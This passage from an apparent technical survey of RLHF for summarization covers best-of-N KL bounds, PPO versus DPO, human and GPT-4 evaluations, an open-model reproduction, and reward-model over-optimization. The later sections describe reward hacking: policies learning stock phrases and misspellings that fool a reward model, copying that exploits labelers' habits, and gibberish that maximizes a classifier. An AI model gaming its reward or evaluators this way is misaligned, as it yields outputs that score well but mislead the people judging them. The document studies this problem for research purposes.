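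The penalty worked as intended throughout. It keeps text close to what the starting model would write, but it doesn't measure whether the reward favors better summaries.

### Best-of-N

Stiennon and colleagues also used a much simpler optimizer, best-of-N. The supervised baseline writes N summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. The baseline doesn't change, and only the order of the scores matters, so there is no β to set.

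Selecting the best summary still changes which summaries come out, and one can calculate the resulting KL divergence without running any model. Rank all the summaries that the baseline might write for a post by their scores, and let u be a summary's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single random summary, every value of u is equally likely. All N summaries rank below some value t with probability t^N, so the best of them has the probability density N × u^(N−1). The average logarithm of this density is the KL divergence:

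KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The table compares the results with the distances of the final PPO policies.

| Policy | Nats from the supervised baseline |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 1.2 |
| Best of 64 | 3.2 |
| Best of 512 | 5.2 |
| PPO, 6.7B | 14 |
| PPO, 1.3B | 18 |

Each doubling of N adds at most about 0.7 nats to the distance. By the formula, reaching 14 nats with best-of-N would take more than three million summaries per post.

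*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers have used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model can give just two answers, each with probability one half, and the reward favors one of them. However large N is, selection can at most make the favored answer certain, which is a move of log 2, or 0.69 nats. For N = 64, the formula gives 3.2 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a different method.

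The formula above is inaccurate when the model is likely to produce the same text more than once, because the ranking then has ties. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. For this bound to stay below 0.1 nats, δ must be below about 1 in 80,000 for N = 64 and about 1 in 5 million for N = 512. A 35-token summary with an average probability of 0.6 per token has a total probability of about 1 in 60 million, so the formula is probably close for most Reddit posts. It could overstate the distance for a short post with one obvious summary.

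### Best-of-N and PPO compared

Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy was further from the supervised baseline. They report this in one sentence without showing the data. The formula for best-of-N's distance gives an upper bound, so the true distance may be shorter, which would only widen the gap. However, the gap could be narrower because they drew the N summaries at a temperature of 0.7, which makes sampling less random than the model's own probabilities. The formula measures the distance from this less random version of the baseline, so it leaves out the effect of the lower temperature.

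PPO probably moves further from the baseline because it learns from noisy estimates of each token's credit, which lead it to also make changes that don't affect the reward. Best-of-N only changes how often summaries of different ranks appear. Beirami and colleagues cite later theoretical work that found best-of-N close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. KL divergence from the baseline is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods, since 10 nats of PPO may involve less useful change than 5 nats of best-of-N.

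The drawback of best-of-N is the compute it needs for each post. Best-of-64 has to generate 64 summaries and score them all with the reward model, while a PPO policy writes just one. The million summaries generated in a whole PPO run would be enough for best-of-64 on only 15,625 posts. Best-of-N was more useful to the researchers as a research tool, because they could test a new reward model without a training run. They also sent some of the selected summaries to labelers, so that the next reward model could learn from them.

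### What the training runs required

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, or about 28 seconds of GPU time for each summary in the run. Much of that GPU time is due to the number of networks involved. Besides the policy, which writes the summaries, training uses a value network to predict the reward, a reward model to score the summaries, and the unchanged supervised baseline to supply the probabilities for the KL penalty. Each of the four networks has 6.7 billion parameters, for a total of about 27 billion.

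Ziegler and colleagues had saved memory by using one network as both policy and value network. Stiennon and colleagues compared this with using two separate networks, which reached clearly higher rewards. Early in training, the value predictions are poor and need large corrections, which in a shared network can damage what the policy has already learned about writing. Separating the networks also let the team start the value network from the reward model, which already contained much of what the value network needed to predict.

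Starting the policy from the supervised baseline probably helped too, because PPO can only reinforce what the policy produces, and the baseline already produces plausible summaries. The KL penalty is also measured against the baseline, so it keeps the policy near competent summaries instead of general web text.

The team also found that storing the networks' parameters with 32 bits instead of 16 improved reinforcement learning. They had trained the TL;DR supervised baselines with 16 bits and forgot to correct for this when comparing them with the reinforcement learning policies. They estimate that the difference had less effect than a 20% increase in model size, which is too little to explain the policies' advantage in the human evaluations.

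### Whether reinforcement learning is necessary

One can object that the OpenAI projects combined two separable ideas, learning from people's preferences and tuning a language model by reinforcement learning, and that their success doesn't show that both were needed. PPO would work the same way with any other score, including ROUGE, and comparisons can be useful without PPO. Labelers could, for example, mark the exact words that make a summary false, and supervised training could then make those words less probable. This would avoid compressing the judgment into a single score and then using a million episodes to work out which tokens the judgment was about.

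The 2020 experiments can't rule this out. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to have labelers spend the same amount of time writing high-quality summaries, then train a supervised model on them, but considered it too expensive. They also found that best-of-N summaries were as good as PPO's at equal reward, which even supports the objection, because best-of-N uses the same preferences without reinforcement learning.

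A more direct test came from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) would be extremely expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible summary. But the pairwise loss for reward models uses only the difference between two summaries' scores. Both summaries belong to the same document, so Z(x) cancels out. What remains is a loss for training the policy directly on the comparisons:

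L = −log σ(β log(π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x))),

where y₁ is the summary that the labeler chose, y₂ is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen summary and halved that of the rejected one. The difference is then 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% chance of the labeler's choice, and the loss is 0.41.

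DPO needs no separate reward model or value network, and the policy doesn't generate text during training. The labels and the starting model are the same as before, and β still controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from that model. Like the loss for reward models, the DPO loss gives little weight to pairs that are already in the right order. Without this weighting, raising the probability of chosen texts and lowering that of rejected ones could make the model's output degenerate.

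Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on TL;DR, using the comparisons from the 2020 project and a model with about 6 billion parameters. In GPT-4's comparisons with the reference summaries, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. DPO's best result also exceeded that of best-of-N. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 points. Training the model only to imitate the chosen summaries did not significantly improve on the supervised baseline, so the rejected summaries contain much of the useful information.

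These results show that a model can learn from comparisons without reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence that DPO is better than PPO, since PPO is hard to tune and the baseline may not have performed as well as PPO can. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers had already preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, though people and GPT-4 don't always agree.

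In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) got the opposite ranking on the same dataset with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 again judged the model's summaries against the reference summaries, and the win rates are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Win rate | Nats from the supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 31.6% | 0 |
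| DPO | 52.6% | 37 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 16 |
| PPO with dataset resets | 70.2% | 17 |

The last row is the researchers' own method, in which the policy often continues a partial summary from the dataset instead of starting from scratch. Since they were proposing a form of PPO, they may have tuned DPO less carefully, just as the inventors of DPO may have done with PPO.

DPO moved more than twice as far from the baseline as PPO and still did worse, probably because its loss involves only the summaries in the dataset. If training makes a bad summary outside the dataset more probable, the loss does not directly correct this. PPO scores and penalizes the summaries that the policy is currently writing, so it has a chance to correct the problem.

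*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) separates the choice of algorithm from the choice of training data. Its experiments, also on TL;DR, compare offline DPO, trained on the fixed dataset, with online DPO, trained on newly generated summaries, using the same loss and settings for both. The researchers tuned the offline version extensively, and it scored much higher than in earlier papers. The online version still did better, even when the evaluation excluded GPT-4o. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgments.

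The objection is right about PPO, because a simpler algorithm can learn from the same comparisons. But the online version still needs a way to score its new summaries, and without new human labels, that has to be a model trained on the old ones. The hardest part of the 2020 procedure to replace seems to be the cycle in which the policy writes new summaries and learns from a reward model's scores.

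## Testing the result against ROUGE with human judges

A rising reward during training shows that the optimizer works, but people must judge whether the summaries have improved. They can judge whether training on a learned reward produces better summaries than training on ROUGE, and whether the trained policy beats supervised models and the human-written references. Of the three projects, only Böhm and colleagues' used reinforcement learning to train the same summarizer on both rewards, so the evidence comparing learned rewards with ROUGE comes largely from one small experiment. OpenAI's comparisons with references are more extensive but harder to interpret.

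### One summarizer, two rewards

ExtAbsRL, the abstractive system, selects sentences from an article and rephrases them. Böhm and colleagues compared the original version, whose sentence selector was trained with ROUGE as the reward, with a version whose selector was trained with their reward model. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 randomly chosen CNN/DM articles from 1 to 3, considering content, conciseness, grammar and faithfulness to the article. The ROUGE scores in the table are for the whole test set.

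| Reward | Average rating | Share of articles with the higher rating | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 1.75 | 15% | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 |
| Learned | 2.20 | 75% | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 |

The learned reward won on 15 articles, lost on 3 and tied on 2. A sign test shows how easily this could happen by luck. If the two rewards were equally good, each of the 18 untied articles would be like a coin toss, and the probability of three losses or fewer would be

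(1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2¹⁸ = 0.0038,

where the four numbers count the ways to lose 0, 1, 2 or 3 times. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives 0.0075, close to the p-value of 0.0057 that the paper reports for the difference in average ratings. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the learned reward's share of untied articles runs from 59% to 96%. The test also covers only the choice of articles. Three other raters, or a second training run of each version, might have given a different result.

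Some of the advantage came from avoiding repetition. With ROUGE as the reward, six summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two for the learned reward. If four of the 15 wins came from this alone, the remaining 11 wins to 3 would have a p-value of 0.06. Those wins still count because repetition is a fault, but the evidence that the learned reward improved anything else is weaker.

The raters were less satisfied with these summaries than other raters were with extractive summaries in a separate test, partly because rephrasing introduced errors. One article reported that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had been almost two hours late for a workout and that his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, had promised to be punctual. The system wrote "Mayweather has promised to be on time for the fight". Neither reward influenced the rephrasing.

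The extractive test had five raters and 30 articles. It compared NeuralTD, trained on the learned reward, with two systems trained on ROUGE: Refresh, a sentence selector from 2018, and ExtAbsRL without its rephrasing step.

| System | Average rating | Share of articles with the highest rating | ROUGE-1 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | 2.52 | 70.0% | 39.6 | 85.6 |
| Refresh | 2.27 | 33.3% | 40.0 | 83.4 |
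| ExtAbsRL, selection only | 1.66 | 6.7% | 41.5 | 94.5 |

The raters' order is the reverse of the ROUGE order. (The shares add up to more than 100% because of ties.) The researchers attribute ExtAbsRL's high ROUGE scores to its longer summaries, citing evidence that ROUGE tends to rise with length in this range. They also point out that four of its 30 summaries repeated sentences and had an average rating of 1.2. Repetition can't explain much of its poor average, though, since leaving out those four summaries would raise the average only from 1.66 to about 1.73.

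This test is weaker evidence about the reward itself, because the systems differ in much more than their rewards, including NeuralTD's bonus for selecting an article's first three sentences. The raters did not see lead-3 summaries, so their ratings cannot show how much of NeuralTD's advantage came from the bonus.

### Selecting summaries with ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their reward models using best-of-N sampling. For each post, they generated up to 2,048 summaries with the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline and kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models. Two of these were the final models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The third was an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about three-quarters as many comparisons.

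As judged by labelers, the quality of summaries selected with ROUGE peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models. It also seemed to fall faster after the peak.

This test favored ROUGE in one respect, because the selection could use a human-written reference summary of the same post. The reward models had only the post, and a policy trained on ROUGE would have to summarize new posts without a reference. But the reference also limits how well ROUGE can do, since a summary identical to the reference can at best tie with it.

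The researchers did not run PPO with ROUGE as the reward, and best-of-N is a much weaker optimizer. Even the best of 2,048 summaries is at most 6.6 nats from the baseline, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the final PPO policies. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that collecting human feedback would be pointless if reinforcement learning on ROUGE did equally well. The reviewer added that the human-feedback policies also had good ROUGE scores, and wondered whether ROUGE tracked people's satisfaction after all.

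ROUGE scores matched human judgments in some of the results. On news articles, the human-feedback policies scored higher than the supervised baselines trained on the same Reddit posts, and labelers also preferred them. On TL;DR, the policies scored slightly lower than the baselines when every model always chose its most probable token, but higher when the models sampled more randomly. The 2024 experiments by Chang and colleagues show a clearer discrepancy between ROUGE and preference judgments. Their supervised baseline and PPO policy had almost the same ROUGE-L score on TL;DR, 24.9 and 25.0, although the policy's summaries won about twice as often as the baseline's when GPT-4 compared them with the references.

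None of this shows what summaries PPO would have produced with ROUGE as its reward. The closest evidence is the 2017 experiment by Paulus and colleagues, in which training on ROUGE-L alone made the summaries much harder to read. But they used a different algorithm without a KL penalty, and a penalty might well have prevented the broken-off sentences.

### Against the reference summaries on Reddit

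For their main evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues had each model summarize posts it had not trained on, and labelers compared each summary with the post's reference summary. A model that wrote as well as the Reddit users would be preferred 50% of the time. All models always chose the most probable next token, which had worked better than random sampling in the researchers' tests.

Judges preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the smaller policy would beat the larger supervised model in about 67% of direct comparisons. The 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback policy won against the reference summaries about 70% of the time. OpenAI concluded that human feedback had a very large effect on quality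 compared with both supervised training and a larger model.

Labelers' mistakes probably make these differences look smaller than they are. In this evaluation, two labelers who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time. If each pair has a right answer, and labelers miss it independently and equally often, then each labeler is wrong about 16% of the time. Such errors pull every result toward 50%, so a measured 61% would correspond to a true rate of about 66%, and a measured 43% to about 40%. This correction is rough because real disagreements are partly a matter of taste.

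Winning against these references doesn't mean writing better than a careful person. Ziegler and colleagues' policy had won 96% of such comparisons a year earlier mostly by copying, and the references themselves vary a lot in quality. To find out what had improved, the 2020 team had labelers score summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- Coverage is how much of the post's important information the summary contains. A summary that lacks at least one important piece of information gets a 4.
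- Accuracy is whether the post supports what the summary states. Any unsupported statement, however small, limits the score to 5.
- Coherence is how easy the summary is to understand on its own.
- Overall quality takes in all three, along with anything else the labeler considers important.

The human-feedback policies beat the supervised baselines on all four quality measures, especially coverage. Coverage also correlated closely with the overall score across models, while every model did well on coherence. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% for the references. As expected, the baseline scored slightly below the references it had learned to imitate.

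The summaries of the post about a first date illustrate better coverage. The supervised baseline wrote that the man was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days earlier, and asked what to bring and do. It left out that he had never been on a date. The human-feedback policy included this, along with the cycling and his nerves, though it also used a word on "Thanks!" The researchers chose this example because the post was short, so it may not be typical.

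### How much of the advantage is length

To estimate how much the human-feedback policies gained by writing longer summaries, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' comparisons. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = s_A − s_B + c × log(length of A / length of B),

where p is the probability that a labeler chooses the summary by model A over the one by model B, s_A and s_B are the two models' strengths, and c is the effect of length. Once the regression has estimated these numbers, setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves a preference rate adjusted for length.

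For example, suppose a policy wins 70% of comparisons with summaries that are 20% longer than the references. If c is 1.25, the length term contributes 1.25 × log 1.2 = 0.23, and without it the policy would win 65%.

Adjusting for length lowered the human-feedback policies' win rates against the references by about five points, so the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of the gap between that policy and the supervised baseline of the same size. The adjustment is more reliable because the limits on reference length left the references and the policies' summaries with overlapping lengths. The policy beat the supervised baseline in every length group.

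The adjustment may remove too much, because a policy that uses the available space to include a missing fact has written a better summary. It may also remove too little, because the regression assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect whichever models wrote the summaries. If extra words impressed labelers mainly in fluent, well-organized summaries, some of the policy's advantage from length would remain in its strength s.

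### From Reddit to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues also had the Reddit-trained policies summarize CNN/DM articles, without any training on news. The policies' summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on CNN/DM, so the labelers scored each summary from 1 to 7 instead of comparing pairs. The researchers asked them to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the reference summaries had started out as bullet points.

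The table includes T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model from Google that was trained on CNN/DM. The fourth column gives the researchers' estimate of how much a model's average score rises with every 100 extra characters. The last column uses these estimates to adjust each score to a length of 175 characters, the average for the larger human-feedback policy.

| Summaries by | Characters | Overall score | Gain per 100 characters | Score at 175 characters |
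|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, supervised on TL;DR | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 | 4.59 |
| 6.7B, pretrained only | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 | 4.70 |
| 1.3B, human feedback on TL;DR | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 | 4.98 |
| 6.7B, human feedback on TL;DR | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B, supervised on CNN/DM | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 | 4.94 |
| People (references) | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 | 5.35 |
| T5, supervised on CNN/DM | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 | 5.50 |
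| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 | 5.21 |

The larger human-feedback policy performed nearly as well as the supervised model trained on news, and probably better when their summaries were the same length. This is a strong result for a policy whose training posts were mostly about relationships. Its input was also limited to 512 tokens, compared with 1,999 for the news-trained model, though this would have mattered less because news articles put their main facts first.

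Imitating Reddit summaries seems to have contributed little to this. The supervised Reddit baseline scored slightly lower than the pretrained model, which was given only a few example summaries in its input. The policy seems instead to have learned something about summaries in general from the labelers' comparisons.

The researchers suggest that their policies would score higher if they wrote longer summaries. If the larger policy kept gaining 0.87 per 100 characters, it would score 6.46 at the references' length, the highest score in the table. But its summaries rarely differ from their average length by more than about 60 characters, and the estimate would have to hold for an extra 139 characters. The adjusted score for lead-3 is also doubtful, because it assumes summaries far shorter than nearly all the real lead-3 summaries.

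Scoring nearly as high as the references is also less impressive on this dataset than it sounds, because the labelers preferred lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, to the references. In the researchers' sample, only 7 references beat lead-3 by three points or more, while 20, about one in seven of the sample, lost by that much. Leaving out those 20 would have raised the references' relative score by about 0.5, which is most of lead-3's 0.69-point advantage.

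The NeurIPS reviewer asked whether lead-3's higher score meant the trained models were useless on this dataset or the dataset was unsuitable for research. The researchers attribute the result mostly to the dataset, and think it may be a mistake to treat the highlights as reference summaries.

A later test of transfer was less favorable. Chang and colleagues tested their TL;DR policies on CNN/DM and had GPT-4 compare the results with the references. The PPO policy won 8.5% of the time, and a supervised model trained on CNN/DM won 10.5%. If they used about 600 articles, as many as the posts they used for TL;DR, the difference is within the margin of error. The low rates for both are more surprising, given how critical the 2020 labelers had been of the references. The models were smaller, with 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 may judge news summaries differently.

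### The same labelers for training and testing

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong was concerned that OpenAI's final evaluation seemed to rely on the same labelers who had supplied the training comparisons, which had also been a weakness of the 2019 evaluation. This overlap would put the supervised baselines at a disadvantage, because they had learned only from Reddit users, who may have cared more about amusing their readers than covering every important point.

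Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers in the main TL;DR evaluation agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. This makes it unlikely that they followed a rule of thumb the researchers would have rejected, as the 2019 labelers did. But they had learned OpenAI's standard for a good summary, which other people may not share.

Judges who took no part in the labeling are more useful here. The policies of Chang and colleagues also learned from OpenAI's comparisons, and GPT-4 judged them a large improvement over the supervised baseline. GPT-4 is not entirely independent, since it is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. But it had no reason to favor the habits of the about 80 contractors who did the labeling in 2020, and it reached the same verdict on Reddit summaries as they did.

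### The missing baseline

The human-feedback policies benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers that the supervised baselines did not have. A fairer baseline would have been trained on summaries that the labelers spent the same amount of time writing, but Stiennon and colleagues considered collecting these too expensive.

The labelers could have written many summaries in the time they spent on comparisons. If each comparison took five minutes, for instance, all 64,832 would have taken about 5,400 hours. At ten minutes per summary, that is enough time to write about 32,000, or roughly a quarter as many as the filtered TL;DR dataset contains. These would have been much better than the average "TL;DR" line, and a model trained on them might have closed a good part of the gap.

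The evaluation therefore shows that adding human comparisons to a dataset of uneven quality greatly improves the summaries, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of labelers' time than writing them. Rafailov and colleagues later found that imitating only the preferred summaries in the comparisons gave no significant improvement, which suggests that better examples alone may not be enough. But models wrote most of those summaries, and the better of two mediocre summaries is a poor substitute for one carefully written by a trained labeler.

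The researchers' stronger argument for comparisons is that they expect reward modeling to work better on tasks where writing a good example takes a lot of skill or time, since people can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't easily produce. Summaries of Reddit posts are a weak test of this, because almost anyone can write one.

Another NeurIPS reviewer wanted more comparisons with other groups' systems, particularly PEGASUS, a summarization model from Google. The researchers explain that the PEGASUS team had used much smaller models, with 500 million parameters, on a similar set of Reddit posts and had found their summaries worse than the references. Because their labeling budget was limited, the researchers relied on their own baselines and checked that these were strong. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on CNN/DM had a ROUGE-1 score of 42.5, slightly above the best abstractive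 system of mid-2019 and one point below T5.

The paper also doesn't compare its policies directly with those of 2019, so it can't show which of the many changes since then mattered most. In a forum discussion, *On learning to summarize*, one commenter guessed that the improvement came mainly from better labels and larger models. The commenter pointed out that the KL penalty can't account for it, because Ziegler and colleagues had used one too.

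### A reproduction with open models

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the 2020 procedure using Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They ran the whole procedure with four random seeds for each of three model sizes: 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used one learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, throughout to make the work easier to reproduce, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate separately for different stages and models.

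The reproduction used both the reference summaries and the human comparisons from OpenAI's released data, so it tests the training procedure but not the labeling. GPT-3.5 judged each policy's summaries against the references for accuracy, coverage and coherence. The researchers randomized the order of the two summaries because language models can favor whichever comes first.

Larger models did better at every stage, as in 2020. The reward models, from smallest to largest, agreed with OpenAI's labelers on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of new TL;DR comparisons, and did almost as well on news. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. This can't be compared with the roughly 70% for OpenAI's similar-sized policy, because the judges were different. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, however, the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter policies outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter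 policy OpenAI had released.

The smallest models were unreliable. In two of the four runs with 1 billion parameters, the policy moved about 50 and 85 nats from its supervised baseline, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. These policies ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Their reward was higher than in the other runs even after subtracting the KL penalty, so the problem could not be detected from the training objective. The 1-billion-parameter reward models also agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%. Even if training had gone smoothly, a policy trained on the smallest reward models would have had trouble producing summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred.

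As in the original study, the PPO policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised baselines. They still did better when the researchers compared summaries of similar relative length. The win rate rose with length, which could mean that longer summaries were better or that GPT-3.5 tended to choose longer summaries regardless of quality.

Differences in summary length can make a policy look like a worse summarizer than it is. In a side experiment, the researchers tried rescaling the rewards in each batch and found that it lowered the win rate. But rescaling had also made the summaries shorter, and at equal lengths the two versions performed about the same.

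Much of the paper concerns small details that OpenAI's paper left out or mentioned only briefly. The researchers list more than 20 of them, and several can ruin a training run:

- The reward model's score is meaningful only at the special marker that ends a summary, because training never adjusts the scores at earlier tokens. Those scores were almost always negative, whatever the quality of the text.
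- A policy that doesn't write the end marker within the length limit should receive a fixed score of −1. This gives every summary a defined reward and discourages long ones.
- Many programs use the end marker as filler to bring short texts up to a standard length. Training then ignores the marker along with the filler, so the model never learns to stop and its summaries run on.
- Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, must be off. Otherwise the same token gets a different probability each time, which makes both the KL penalty and PPO's probability ratios unreliable.
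- If a post is too long, the program should remove its last paragraph instead of cutting it off in the middle of a sentence.

Huang and colleagues had to infer some of this from OpenAI's code, and at least one of their guesses differed from the original. They ran PPO on the 116,722 posts in the supervised training set, using each eight or nine times, while OpenAI had used the larger set of posts whose summaries it had not filtered. The main result did not depend on this choice.

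The paper's sample summaries also show an error that the win rates don't reflect. In one post, a mother wakes the writer with a loud television, and the writer takes revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" with enough bass to shake the walls. A 1-billion-parameter PPO policy wrote a summary in which the mother's noise shook the walls. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored this summary 1.33, almost the same as the 1.34 it gave the reference, which correctly had the writer playing the music.

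## Recognizing over-optimization of the learned reward

A policy's average reward usually keeps rising throughout training, even after its summaries start to get worse. This is over-optimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimized some policies to find out how far they could optimize against a reward model before the summaries got worse.

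### The 2020 experiment

Anyone with a reward model, a supervised baseline and some labelers can repeat the experiment:

1. Choose one reward model and don't retrain it. The researchers used rm3, an earlier model with 1.3 billion parameters that had learned from about 47,100 comparisons.
2. Train several policies against it with PPO, changing only β, the coefficient of the KL penalty.
3. Measure each policy's KL divergence from the supervised baseline.
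4. Have labelers compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and record how often they choose the policy's.
5. Work out how often the reward model predicts that they will. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores for each post into a probability, which one can average over posts.
6. Plot the predicted and actual rates against the KL divergence.

Small changes in β have a large effect on how far a policy ends up from the baseline. The team trained three policies against rm3, with β set to 0.10, 0.07, and 0.05, and they ended 3.8, 9.4, and 19 nats from the baseline, respectively. Because halving β multiplied the distance by five, the plot needs to show the measured distance rather than β.

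With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With further optimization, their preference leveled off and then fell, while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with the labelers' choices, so using the reward to choose between two heavily optimized policies would have meant picking the worse one.

The gap between predicted and actual human preference appears before quality starts to fall, so it gives an earlier warning. The point at which quality peaks is specific to this reward model. The better the reward model, the more optimization it should tolerate. For example, summary quality peaked sooner when the team selected summaries by ROUGE than when it used the learned rewards.

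### What over-optimized summaries look like

The paper includes summaries by a policy 250 nats from its baseline. For a post by a 28-year-old man who would like to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Summaries of unrelated posts share stock phrases and misspellings. Somebody is stubborn "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", this is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the writer wants help, often spelled "pls halp".

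The researchers note that these summaries are long and bad but still give the rough gist of the post. Some details look wrong, though. One reference summary describes a girlfriend who hides what she does on social networks, but in the policy's version, she snoops through someone's personal things. Another is by a person who lost a job almost a year ago and has trouble getting motivated. In the policy's version, a "kid" is putting off looking for work for medical reasons.

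The phrases probably exaggerate features that really did make summaries better. A good summary of a request for advice includes who is causing the problem, what the writer has tried, what harm the problem does and what the writer wants to know. The policy learned wording that seems to give all this information for any post, whether or not it is true. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model had a milder form of this weakness, in that it favored summaries ending with "What should I do?"

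A policy this over-optimized can be detected without a labeler. If a summary uses the full 48 tokens, 250 nats is 5.2 nats per token, so each token is typically about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the baseline. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the baseline must give these tokens an average probability below 1 in 180, which is easy to flag automatically. Over-optimization is harder to detect closer to the peak, where the summaries still look normal.

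Ziegler and colleagues had seen an extreme version in their 2019 classifier experiment, where the policy wrote gibberish without a KL penalty. Its average score of about 8.0 means that the classifier assigned a 99.97% probability to the text being positive, although the policy wrote the same line for every printed passage. Adding a bonus for varied output kept the policy's entropy near 30 nats, but the text varied only slightly more and was still gibberish, with strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The KL penalty therefore seems to keep the output readable by favoring probable text under the starting model, not by favoring variety.

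Even at less extreme settings, policies that were free to move further from the starting model earned higher rewards but produced less natural text.

### The reward model's errors and the labelers' habits

In the 2020 experiment, labelers could detect the problem because the policies were exploiting the reward model's errors. The copying policies of 2019 exploited the labelers' own habits. Those labelers liked copied sentences and the reward model correctly predicted that they would, so a plot of predicted and actual preference could have shown both rising together. Telling the two problems apart requires a third opinion, from a judge who works more carefully than the labelers did:

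| What the policy has learned | Reward | Labelers' preference | Careful judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write better summaries | rises | rises | rises |
| To exploit the reward model's errors | rises | falls | falls |
| To exploit the labelers' habits | rises | rises | falls or stays flat |

The problems also need different remedies. New comparisons of the policy's current summaries can correct the reward model, because labelers will reject the stock phrases. But if labelers choose copied sentences to save time, more comparisons from them will only teach the reward model to favor copying more consistently.

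### Selecting for error

Over-optimization begins with a statistical effect that occurs even if the reward model has no particular weakness. Suppose again that a score is the summary's true quality, X, plus an independent error, Z. Choosing the summary with the highest score therefore tends to select for a large positive Z as well as a high X.

Suppose a summary's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 64 scores is on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.34 × 1.41 = 3.3. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of this gain, and the winning summary's true quality is only about 1.65 above average.

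Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. (This is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the Yang Gao who worked with Böhm.) With means of zero, the expected quality of a summary that scores c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

For normal distributions, the best prediction of X from the score is a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of X with the score, divided by the variance of the score. Because Z is independent of X, that covariance is Var(X).

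This fraction also equals the square of the correlation between score and quality. Böhm and colleagues' reward model had a correlation of 0.53 with human ratings, so under these assumptions about 28% of an apparent gain would be real. For ROUGE-1, which had a correlation of 0.30, the fraction would be 9%.

This effect can explain why true quality falls short of the score, but not why quality would decline. The fraction is always positive, so expected quality always rises with the score. With equal spreads, the highest-scoring of 2,048 summaries would have a true quality of about 2.4, compared with 1.65 for the highest-scoring of 64. The summaries in the 2020 experiment did get worse, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

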